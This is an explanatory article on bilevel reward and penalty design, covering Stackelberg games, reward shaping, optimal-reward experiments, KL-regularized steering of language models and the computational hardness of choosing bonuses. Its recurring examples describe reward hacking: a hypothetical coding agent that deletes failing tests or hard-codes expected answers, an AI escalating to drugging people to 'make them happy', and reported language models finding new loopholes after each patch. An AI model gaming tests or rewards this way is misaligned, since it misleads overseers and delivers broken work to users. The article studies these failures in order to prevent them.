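# Bilevel design of rewards and penalties for optimizing agents

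## What problem does the designer of a reward or penalty face?

Bilevel reward design is the study of how to choose a reward for an agent that will then optimize it. The designer chooses a reward that is supposed to serve some goal, but the agent pursues the reward itself. "Bilevel" refers to two nested optimization problems. The agent searches for the behavior that earns the most reward, and the designer searches for the reward that makes this behavior best serve the goal. A penalty is a negative reward, so the same analysis applies when the designer wants to stop an agent from doing something.

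Economists have studied this structure since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investor who hires a portfolio manager. The investor wants high returns, while the manager may prefer low risk or a large fee, so the investor has to find terms of pay under which a self-interested manager does roughly what the investor wants. When an AI system replaces the manager, a numerical score replaces the terms of pay, and a learning algorithm maximizes that score as far as it can.

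### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from such a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". The thermostat starts with an essentially random policy and adjusts it over many attempts to earn more reward.

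The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Most versions add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

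Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value V of always moving right satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because after a failed step the agent faces the same position one period later. So V is 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. From the left-hand cell, the value is about 0.857. Always moving right is an optimal policy.

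That calculation starts from a fixed reward, but the designer first has to decide what the reward should be. The designed reward is the function the agent optimizes, including any penalty terms. The true utility represents what the designer actually wants, and scores each policy by how good its results are. The thermostat's owner, for example, probably cares about the heating bill as well as the temperature. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat can earn full reward by running the heater all night, and the owner pays for it. A designed reward that captures only part of the true utility, like the thermostat's, is called a proxy.

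### The bilevel problem

Write r for the designed reward, π for a policy, and J(π; r) for the value of π when the reward is r. A best response to r is any policy that maximizes J(π; r). Write BR(r) for the set of best responses, since there may be several, and U(π) for the designer's true utility. The designer's problem is then

$$\max_{r}\; U(\pi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi \in BR(r) = \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; r).$$

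The designer chooses r to maximize U(π), where π is a best response to r. U does not depend directly on r, so the reward matters to the designer only through the policy it produces. A reward that looks nothing like U is still good if the agent's response to it yields a high U.

This formula has several variants. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the designer adjusts a vector of parameters that sets the reward but cannot change the transition probabilities. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026), the designer makes side payments to several agents at once and subtracts the cost of those payments from its own objective. A designer may also have to keep an existing reward and only be able to subtract penalties from it, possibly with a limit on their total.

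Best response is an idealization. Many real agents are bounded, meaning that limits on computation, memory or learning time keep them from finding the optimal policy. The idealized agent is still the natural place to begin.

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game: one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other player, the follower, observes the commitment and responds. The designer is the leader and the agent is the follower. The order of moves matters, as an example from Garrido-Merchán makes plain. Give the leader the actions Up and Down and the follower the actions Left and Right, with these payoffs:

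| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | leader 2, follower 1 | leader 4, follower 0 |
| Leader plays Down | leader 1, follower 0 | leader 3, follower 1 |

Up gives the leader a higher payoff than Down whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2. Suppose the leader instead publicly commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down otherwise. The follower then does better with Right, and the leader gets 3.49 on average. Down is a worse action for the leader on its own, but committing to play it some of the time helps because it changes the follower's choice. Rewards and penalties likewise benefit the designer only through the agent's reaction, so the agent has to encounter them before it settles on its behavior.

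### A penalty that makes things worse

Suppose a company trains a coding agent and scores it on whether the software passes its tests. The agent can do honest work and fix the bug, delete the failing tests (hack A), or write code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers (hack B). Hack B takes slightly more effort than hack A but is much harder to notice, so the broken software reaches customers.

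| Option | Designed reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5 | 6 |
| Hack A | 10 | −10 |
| Hack B | 8 | −20 |

With no penalties, the agent picks hack A, and the designer gets −10. This is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the designed reward but badly on the true utility. The designer notices the deleted tests and adds a penalty of 6 for deleting them. Hack A now earns 4, which is less than the 5 for honest work, so the agent would work honestly if those were the only two options. But hack B still earns 8, so the agent switches to it. The penalty looks like a complete success to anyone who tracks only how often the agent deletes tests, but the designer's utility has fallen from −10 to −20.

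Increasing the penalty on A alone never makes the agent choose honest work. If B carries no penalty, the agent chooses A when the penalty on A is below 2 and B when it is above 2. For honest work to be strictly the best option, the payoffs of both A and B must fall below 5, which requires a penalty above 5 on A and above 3 on B.

| Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Reward: honest / A / B | Agent's response | True utility |
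|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 / 10 / 8 | Hack A | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 / 4 / 8 | Hack B | −20 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 / 6 / 5 | Hack A | −10 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 / 5 / 6 | Hack B | −20 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 / 5 / 5 | Tie | 6, −10 or −20 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 / 4 / 4 | Honest work | 6 |

Now suppose the penalties may total at most 7, perhaps because heavy penalties make training unstable. The designer can't get the agent to work honestly, since even a tie takes a total of 8. The best remaining option is to leave A as the agent's response, because A does half the damage of B. This is uncomfortable for a designer who has just caught the agent deleting tests, but penalties of 5 and 2 would use the full 7, fall 1 short of a tie, and give the worst result available.

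The designer's utility also changes in jumps. It stays at −10 as the penalty on A rises from zero, then drops to −20 as the penalty passes 2. Ben-Porat and colleagues observe that in general MDPs, too, two nearly identical bonuses can give the designer very different utilities. They also prove that finding the best bonus under a budget is computationally hard.

### What happens at a tie

Penalties of exactly 5 and 3 leave all three options with a reward of 5. The agent is indifferent, so the bilevel problem has no definite answer until someone specifies how the agent chooses among its best responses. The result is 6 under optimistic tie-breaking, where the agent picks the option the designer likes most, and −20 under pessimistic tie-breaking, where it picks the one the designer likes least. Game theorists call these solutions the strong and the weak Stackelberg equilibrium, respectively.

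*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes optimism as the more common assumption in bilevel optimization. It also presents a compromise, which assumes that the agent cooperates with some probability θ and weights the two extremes accordingly. In the coding example the weighted average is 26θ − 20, so penalties of 5 and 3 beat leaving the agent on hack A only if θ is above roughly 0.38. Zeng and colleagues instead assume that the agent takes the most random of its optimal policies. In this example the agent would choose each option a third of the time, for an average utility of −8.

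Ties are common in reward design because a designer on a budget adds just enough reward to change the agent's choice. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which the agent's favorite path through an MDP is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer, while another path is worth 7 and 3.5. The designer has a bonus budget of 1. Adding that bonus to the second path raises its value to the agent to 8, so the agent is indifferent between the two. The designer gets 3.5 only because the model assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the model less general.

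How much tie-breaking matters depends on whether the designer can still adjust the penalties slightly. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) recounts a result by von Stengel and Zamir that the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values are the same in finite two-player games with generic payoffs (no exact coincidences among the numbers). The same holds in the coding example if there is no budget for penalties. Penalties of 5.01 and 3.01 make honest work the agent's only best response, so the way it breaks ties no longer matters. With a budget of exactly 8, the designer cannot add the extra 0.02. An optimistic designer then sets the penalties at 5 and 3 and expects 6, while a pessimistic one leaves the agent on A and accepts −10. *Pure or Unstable* describes the same problem in security games, where constraints on patrol schedules may prevent the defender from making the small adjustment that would settle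 the attacker's choice. When an unfavorable tie-break can give a payoff as low as −20, a designer should want a margin and be wary of any solution that is good only under optimistic tie-breaking.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The move from deleting tests to faking answers is a small example of a pattern described in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment. An agent finds that some behavior X is best, and the designer adds a penalty meant to cover X. The new best option is then often X′, the behavior most similar to X that the penalty does not cover, because behaviors close to X tend to score well for the same reason X did.

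The article gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It turns to cocaine, so they penalize a whole list of drugs, and it starts thinking about inventing one that is not on the list. After later patches, it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to get people to take the drug voluntarily. After some of the patches, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage for a while and everything seems fine.

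The coding example leaves out those quiet periods, because hack B was available from the start and a careful designer could have found it. Suppose the designer sets penalties of 6 and 4, gets honest work, and then trains the agent further until it discovers hack C, which has a reward of 7. The agent switches to C, and penalties that were correct before the extra training now produce a bad result. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* treats the pattern as much the same whether the designer modifies the reward or keeps it and adds a constraint.

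The designer must therefore judge a penalty by comparing U at the agent's old policy with U at its best response to the reward with the penalty included. The designer cannot tell whether the penalty raises U just from how bad the penalized behavior was and how thoroughly the penalty removes it.

Recent experiments with language models fit this pattern. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports on models trained in simulated rule systems, including one for pharmaceutical patents and one for credit cards, with new patches added as the models exploited loopholes. The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of these environments. Scores peaked early in most of them, but new loopholes accumulated until the end. In the patent and credit card environments, later exploits used the same mechanism as earlier ones, adapted to the wording of the patches. Many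 of the patches had addressed only the visible form of an exploit, not its mechanism.

Penalties can still be useful. According to Arbital, the pattern requires an agent that searches for whatever achieves its goal and a domain too rich for the designer to list every near neighbor of the bad behavior. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can check every square. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a coding testbed that is closer to tic-tac-toe than to the happiness example. A model there can earn the proxy reward without the true one only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches every version of the hack, as if one detector covered A, B and anything else of the same kind in the worked example. A flat penalty for tampering let true reward recover and keep improving during training. Raising the penalty also reduced hacking on coding problems from outside the testbed, from 38% to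 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital article. He agreed with the basic point but doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes some goal minus an ad hoc penalty, since such a design "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. The reply was that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers intended. This is still the main point of disagreement. The file-tampering experiment is some evidence against Christiano on the narrower question of what people will build, because it used a flat penalty added to a proxy reward, and the penalty worked.

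Arbital recommends approving good strategies instead of listing bad ones, and the coding example supports this. A bonus of slightly more than 5 on honest work raises its reward above those of both A and B, and is smaller than the two penalties combined. It also puts honest work above any hack discovered later with a reward of 10 or less. But the designer must be able to recognize honest work reliably, because a hack that can pass for honest work gets the bonus too.

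### Changes that leave the best response alone

Designers also modify rewards to help an agent learn faster. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time, so the designer adds small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. It can go wrong in the same way as a penalty. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes researchers who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

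In the slides' example, an agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back again then gains 1 point, so an agent that repeats this forever will eventually collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, in any way at all. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add the amount

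$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The change leaves the set of optimal policies the same. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, so the additions over a whole path sum to −Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward also falls by 3 with each step back, so a round trip still reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the change.

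Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only kind of change that is safe in every MDP, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

This result does not help with the coding agent, because potential-based shaping would add the same amount to honest work, hack A and hack B, and A would remain the best response. Potential-based shaping suits a designer whose reward already has the right optimum but whose agent is slow to find it. A designer who needs to change the best response has to modify the reward in some other way, such as with the penalties on A and B, and gives up the guarantee.

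### Rewards learned from human judgments

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training language models, designers learn the reward from human judgments instead of writing it by hand. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, they start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect people's judgments about which of several answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgments. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The language model is the agent, the reward model supplies the designed reward, and the true utility is how well the answers serve the people who use them. The reward model's score is at best correlated with this utility, so under heavy optimization the score keeps rising while real quality improves for a time and then declines. To limit this,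 most RLHF implementations in 2026 use KL regularization, which subtracts a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the model it started from. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution has moved, multiplied by a coefficient, β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The agent's best response is then a compromise between scoring well and staying close, so the designer has to judge β, like the size of any penalty, by the behavior it produces.

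## Why might the best reward differ from the designer's own goal?

The coding agent went wrong because passing tests is only a proxy for working software. If the designer could write down the true utility exactly, using it as the reward would fix this problem for an agent that optimizes perfectly. But real agents plan only a few steps ahead, misjudge their surroundings or run out of time to learn, and such an agent sometimes serves the designer's goal better when its reward differs from that goal.

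### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, came to this question from biology. Evolution favors animals that leave more offspring, yet animals also explore and play for no immediate gain. To study how such motives could arise, they defined a search for the best reward, with four ingredients. The agent A is a fixed learning algorithm, including all its limits. A set 𝓡 contains the reward functions the agent can use. A probability distribution P describes the environments the agent may face. A fitness function F gives a score to h, the full history of what the agent does and observes in its lifetime. The optimal reward is

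$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

A reward r is evaluated by drawing an environment E from P, running the agent there with r as its reward, and scoring the resulting history. The optimal reward has the highest average score. This score, called fitness, corresponds to the true utility. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaces evolution with a human designer. The problem is still bilevel, but the inner problem no longer has to produce a best response. A(r) is whatever the agent actually does with the reward r, including its early mistakes.

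Let r_U be the reward that pays out exactly the true utility. A perfect optimizer with this reward finds a policy whose U is as high as any policy's can be. Another reward can only lead it to some other policy, so for every r

$$U(A(r)) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} U(\pi) \;=\; U(A(r_U)).$$

Ties among the best responses to r_U don't matter here, because they all give the designer the same utility. For a bounded agent, the equality on the right fails because U(A(r_U)) falls short of the maximum, and a different reward may recover part of the difference. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, notes that the search cannot leave the designer worse off as long as r_U is among the candidates.

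In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, though only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but it then spent too little time eating.

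An agent with unlimited time could work out from the food reward alone that it needs to drink. With the penalty, an agent with limited time doesn't have to discover this in every new environment and only has to learn where the water is.

### Rewards for play and exploration

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the useful behavior, opening boxes, could have no payoff for the first half of the agent's life. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe it in more detail in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The grid contained two boxes, in corners that varied from one environment to the next. When the agent opened a box that held food, the food was available for one step and then escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps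 and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

The researchers searched 54,000 rewards. For the condition with the late food, the best one gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, depending on whether one or both boxes were open. It gave −0.05 for most hungry steps, but only −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half-open. The agent therefore kept opening empty boxes, which looks like play. When the food arrived, it had already learned the way to the boxes and how to open them. An agent with the best reward based only on eating had to learn this from step 10,000 onward, and mostly loitered near one box until it closed. The playful agent ran back and forth between the two, which was faster on average than waiting. As with thirst, the balance was delicate, since some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often but the agent then failed to stop and eat.

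The second experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* used an agent with a different weakness. A 3-by-3 grid had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could not see a worm until it was on the same square. It also planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it had no record of which corridors it had already checked.

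The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action repeated immediately earns 0, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the averages were:

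| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the designer's own goal) | 1.1 |
| None (random behavior) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

With the designer's own goal as its reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. Its faulty model predicted food where the agent had found food before, so the agent got stuck. The novelty reward kept it moving systematically through the corridors.

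Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved preserves optimal plans, could not have done this. Singh and colleagues point out that its effect fades as the agent learns, whereas the agent with the boxes needs a reason to keep opening them for 10,000 steps. In the corridors, the agent failed because it followed the plan that was optimal under its model, so shaping would not have prevented the failure.

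### Matching the reward to the limit

If these gains come from compensating for a limit, they should disappear when the limit is removed. Sorg and colleagues tested this by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan, from 0 to 9. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, which was never more than 8 planning steps away. At each depth, they searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty and compared it with rewarding eating alone, averaging the results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

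At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because an agent that does not plan acts at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9 the agent could always plan a route to the worm, and no reward improved on the designer's own. At depths in between, the novelty bonus helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. A designer should therefore expect the largest benefit for agents of intermediate ability.

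The limit also determines what kind of reward helps. In another of their environments, the shortest route to food led through a dark room covering two squares that the agent could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other, and it ate only 0.014 worms per step. The best reward contained a large penalty for entering situations that the agent's model predicted badly, and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried, so that it would build a model in the first place. With this reward, the agent took the long way around and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost exactly as many as the best possible agent that avoids the room. The designer had no objection to dark rooms, so the penalty was useful only because this agent handled them badly.

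Sorg and colleagues found that the same reward also worked, unchanged, in an environment where a fan blew the agent away from the food, an effect the agent's model again failed to capture. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.081 with a reward fitted to the new environment and 0.034 with a reward only for eating.

A designer could instead try to improve the agent itself. On Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, the researchers varied how finely the agent divided the possible positions and speeds. The designer's goal was to finish in as few steps as possible, but rewarding the height of the tip worked better than rewarding that goal directly at every resolution except the coarsest. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward improved performance more than adjusting the resolution further.

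### Counting the cost of the search

Trying 54,000 rewards, each over many simulated lifetimes, takes far more computation than one agent uses in its life. The designer might have done better to use that computation for a more capable agent. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward makes the agent do better than the designer's own reward does, no matter how much computation it took to find. Strong mitigation means that, within a fixed budget of computation, an agent that uses part of the budget to look for a better reward beats every agent of the same family that uses all of it to pursue the designer's reward directly. The experiments with boxes and corridors establish only weak mitigation, which can still be valuable if the designer uses the reward for long enough that the benefit outweighs the computation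 used in the search.

To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts. One part plans actions to maximize a reward, and the other keeps adjusting that reward, in some versions with a gradient method, based on how well the agent meets the designer's goal. They compared these agents with ordinary planners on a small foraging task, with equal computing time per decision. The two-part agents did better when that time was below about 0.22 milliseconds. Above that, using the time to plan further ahead worked better, and the ordinary planner that looked furthest ahead acted optimally.

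On the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per move at the most demanding planning settings. But with equal time, the agent that adjusted its reward scored higher against a fixed opponent than the agent that didn't. It ran fewer simulated games per move, but the learned reward made those games more useful for choosing moves.

### A language model held near its base

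KL regularization creates a similar gap in language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the model as the follower in a Stackelberg game and ask which reward the leader should choose. Fix a prompt, and write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives the answer y. With a reward r, the regularized model chooses the probabilities π(y) that maximize

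$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. To find the best response, define

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective, and the π₀ terms cancel, leaving

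$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π = π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the only best response and no tie-breaking rule is needed. The model multiplies each base probability by e^{r(y)/β} and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, exaggerating the user's preference offsets the bias of the base model. The model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values these at 1 and 2, and β is 1. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the weights are 0.9e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, so the neutral reply has a probability of 0.23 and the user's average utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1e³ ≈ 2.01, which raises the neutral reply's probability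 to 0.69 and the user's average utility to 1.69.

This gain depends on leaving the KL cost out of the true utility. If the designer also valued staying close to the base model, with the same weight β, the honest reward would score 1.16 and the exaggerated one 0.69. The model would then optimize the designer's full objective perfectly, so no reward could beat the honest one. With only two answers, the exaggeration also has the same effect as dividing β by three. Wang and colleagues distinguish their method from tuning β because the reward they derive adapts to each prompt.

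They restrict every reward to lie between 0 and a cap B, and prove that the best reward then has a threshold. An answer gets B if its utility is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The proof considers a small change in the reward of one answer. If Ū is the user's average utility under the current reward, then

$$\frac{\partial \bar U}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y)\,\big(U(y) - \bar U\big).$$

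Raising the reward for an answer with above-average utility raises the model's average utility, so the designer should raise that reward to the cap and lower the reward for any below-average answer to 0. The utility threshold for receiving the cap is therefore the average utility that the model achieves under the resulting reward. In the political example with a cap of 3, the threshold is 1.69, so rewards of 0 and 3 are best. In practice, the method estimates the threshold for each prompt from a sample of the base model's answers.

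The threshold reward does not always favor only the best answer. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 4, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and β is still 1 and the cap 3. Rewarding only the best answer yields an average utility of 1.58, because the base model rarely gives it. Rewarding the best two equally yields 1.83, the optimum. Using the true utility as the reward yields 1.63.

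Without a cap, the optimal reward for the best answer would be unlimited. This is a problem because the designer doesn't know the true utility. In practice, U comes from a learned reward model, which becomes unreliable far from the base model's usual answers. The cap limits how far the model can move. For answers of at most T tokens (words or pieces of words), the researchers show that the KL divergence is at most TB/β. As they strengthened an uncapped reward on an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model's scores rose, but the judge, GPT-4, rated the answers at least as good as the base model's less than 40% of the time. A tight cap prevented this. The theorem does not determine the size of the cap, so the designer has to find it by trial.

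Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold reward on two models and two sets of prompts. They used the reward to steer each model during text generation, without retraining. The smoothed threshold gave the highest average score in every setting they reported. In one setting, the average was 2.95 for the base model, 3.10 with the reward model used directly, and 3.37 with the smoothed threshold. They left out one steering method on one of the models because it had already failed with the original reward.

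The reward model that steered the answers also scored them, so independent checks matter more. GPT-4 rated the new answers as good as or better than those from the unmodified reward in 67% of comparisons on average (range 59% to 75%). This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%, and the low end of the range may reflect little improvement. The new answers also scored higher under a second reward model, but the size of the gain varied. The score rose from 3.20 to 3.40 in one case and only from −4.58 to −4.52 in another.

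Smoothing the threshold departs from the theorem, which favors a sharp one. With a large cap, sharper thresholds eventually made the answers worse. The real system only approximates the best response in the formula, and its U is an estimate.

### When the limits change

A reward that compensates for an agent's weakness can become a handicap once the weakness is gone. Sorg gives an example in which this happens abruptly. An agent on a grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to catch a fish worth 1. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward encourages eating worms and heavily penalizes eating fish, because the agent would have too little time left after learning to fish for the learning to be worthwhile. From 26,000 steps onward, the best reward instead penalizes eating worms and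 encourages eating fish. An agent that keeps the earlier reward in a longer lifetime continues to eat worms and avoid fish. The lifetime at which the best reward changes also depends on how often the agent tries random actions, so changing that ordinary training setting can make the reward wrong.

The three-answer example has the same weakness. Suppose the designer fits the threshold reward to the original base model, and a better base model later replaces it, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the answers worth 1, 2 and 4. The average utilities are then:

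| Rewards for the three answers | Original base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | 1.63 | 3.54 |
| 0, 3, 3 (best for the original) | 1.83 | 2.66 |
| 0, 0, 3 (best for the new one) | 1.58 | 3.78 |

The old reward scores the second and third answers the same, which made sense when the third was very rare. With the new model, it misses most of the possible gain, and the true utility does much better without any fitting. A designer who uses a fitted reward should therefore compare it again with the true utility, or the best available estimate of it, whenever the agent changes. The reward from the dark room still worked in the windy environment, but the agent was the same in both.

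Continually refitting the reward, as the two-part agents do, is a natural remedy, but it is harder when the agent is still learning. In a simulated taxi task, Bratman and colleagues found that one such agent did much better than ordinary planners at short decision times if it started with a correct model of the environment, but did poorly if it had to learn the model as it went. They suggest that the planner's behavior may have kept changing while the other part was still searching for rewards that suited it.

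## How hard is it to find the best reward or penalty?

The searches for rewards that encourage play and exploration tested tens of thousands of candidates one by one. A better method is available for the coding agent, which has only three possible responses. For each response, the designer can find the smallest penalties that make the agent choose it, then keep the best response whose penalties fit the budget. This method becomes impractical when the agent makes many decisions, because an agent that faces 20 separate three-way choices has 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion.

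Several versions of reward design are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, so they expect any algorithm for these problems to take impractically long on some large inputs.

### Spending a limited bonus budget

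In the model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, the designer can only add to the agent's existing reward. The designer assigns a bonus of zero or more to each pair of a state and an action, and all the bonuses, including those the agent never collects, may total at most B.

Their small example, introduced earlier to illustrate ties, has a budget of 1. Three of its paths matter:

| Path | Value to the agent | Value to the designer | Bonus needed |
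|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's favorite | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Designer's favorite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Each path has two steps, and the agent's favorite and the compromise share the first step. A bonus on that step would raise the value of both paths, so the designer puts the whole budget on the second step of the compromise. This creates the tie described earlier, which raises the designer's utility from 2 to 3.5. The designer would prefer the third path, but the budget is too small to get the agent to choose it.

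If the agent's actions have no random effects, the designer can get the agent to follow a path exactly when the path's value to the agent is within B of the value of the agent's favorite path. The last column of the table follows this rule. The designer then has to find the qualifying path that is best for itself. This is easy when there are few paths, but the number grows quickly when paths split and rejoin. Two options at each of 50 steps give about 10¹⁵ paths. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by relating it to the known problem of finding the shortest route through a network when the route's total weight must stay under a limit.

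### From the knapsack problem to bonuses

Random transitions make the problem hard in a different way. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Each of n items has a value vᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and the task is to choose the items with the highest total value whose total cost is at most C. Ben-Porat and colleagues turn any such problem into a bonus problem:

1. Give the MDP a start state and one room for each item. From the start, the agent lands in each room with probability 1/n.
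2. In room i, the agent can go right, which is worth 0 to both parties, or left, which costs the agent cᵢ and gives the designer vᵢ.
3. Set the budget B equal to C. Without a bonus the agent always goes right. It goes left in room i only if the bonus there is at least cᵢ, so a smaller bonus is wasted and a larger one is no better than cᵢ.
4. The designer's utility is then 1/n times the total value of the rooms it has paid for. The best set of rooms is the best set of items, so a fast method for choosing bonuses would also solve the knapsack problem.

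Suppose three rooms have costs of 6, 5 and 5 and values of 9, 7 and 7, and the budget is 10. A designer who always funds the bonus that looks best at the moment would choose the first room, which offers the most value per unit of budget. That leaves 4, which is too little for either of the other rooms, so the designer's utility is 9/3 = 3. Funding the other two rooms instead gives 14/3, or about 4.67.

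The agent's choice in this construction is easy because it makes only one comparison in each room. The designer has the harder problem of dividing the budget among all the rooms before knowing where the agent will land. If the same tree had no randomness, every policy would lead to a single endpoint, and the designer could just compare the endpoints.

### What the approximation algorithms guarantee

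An NP-hard problem may still have fast algorithms that come close to the best solution. Ben-Porat and colleagues give two such algorithms, each for a restricted kind of MDP.

Their algorithm STAR handles trees, in which each state can be reached from only one other state, though chance may decide where an action leads. For any small α, STAR spends at most B(1 + α) and gives the designer at least as much utility as the best possible plan with budget B. With a budget of 100 and α = 0.01, for instance, it may spend 101 and does at least as well as the best plan that costs 100. Its running time is polynomial, growing in proportion to

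$$|A|\,|S|\,k\,\left(\frac{|S|}{\alpha}\right)^3,$$

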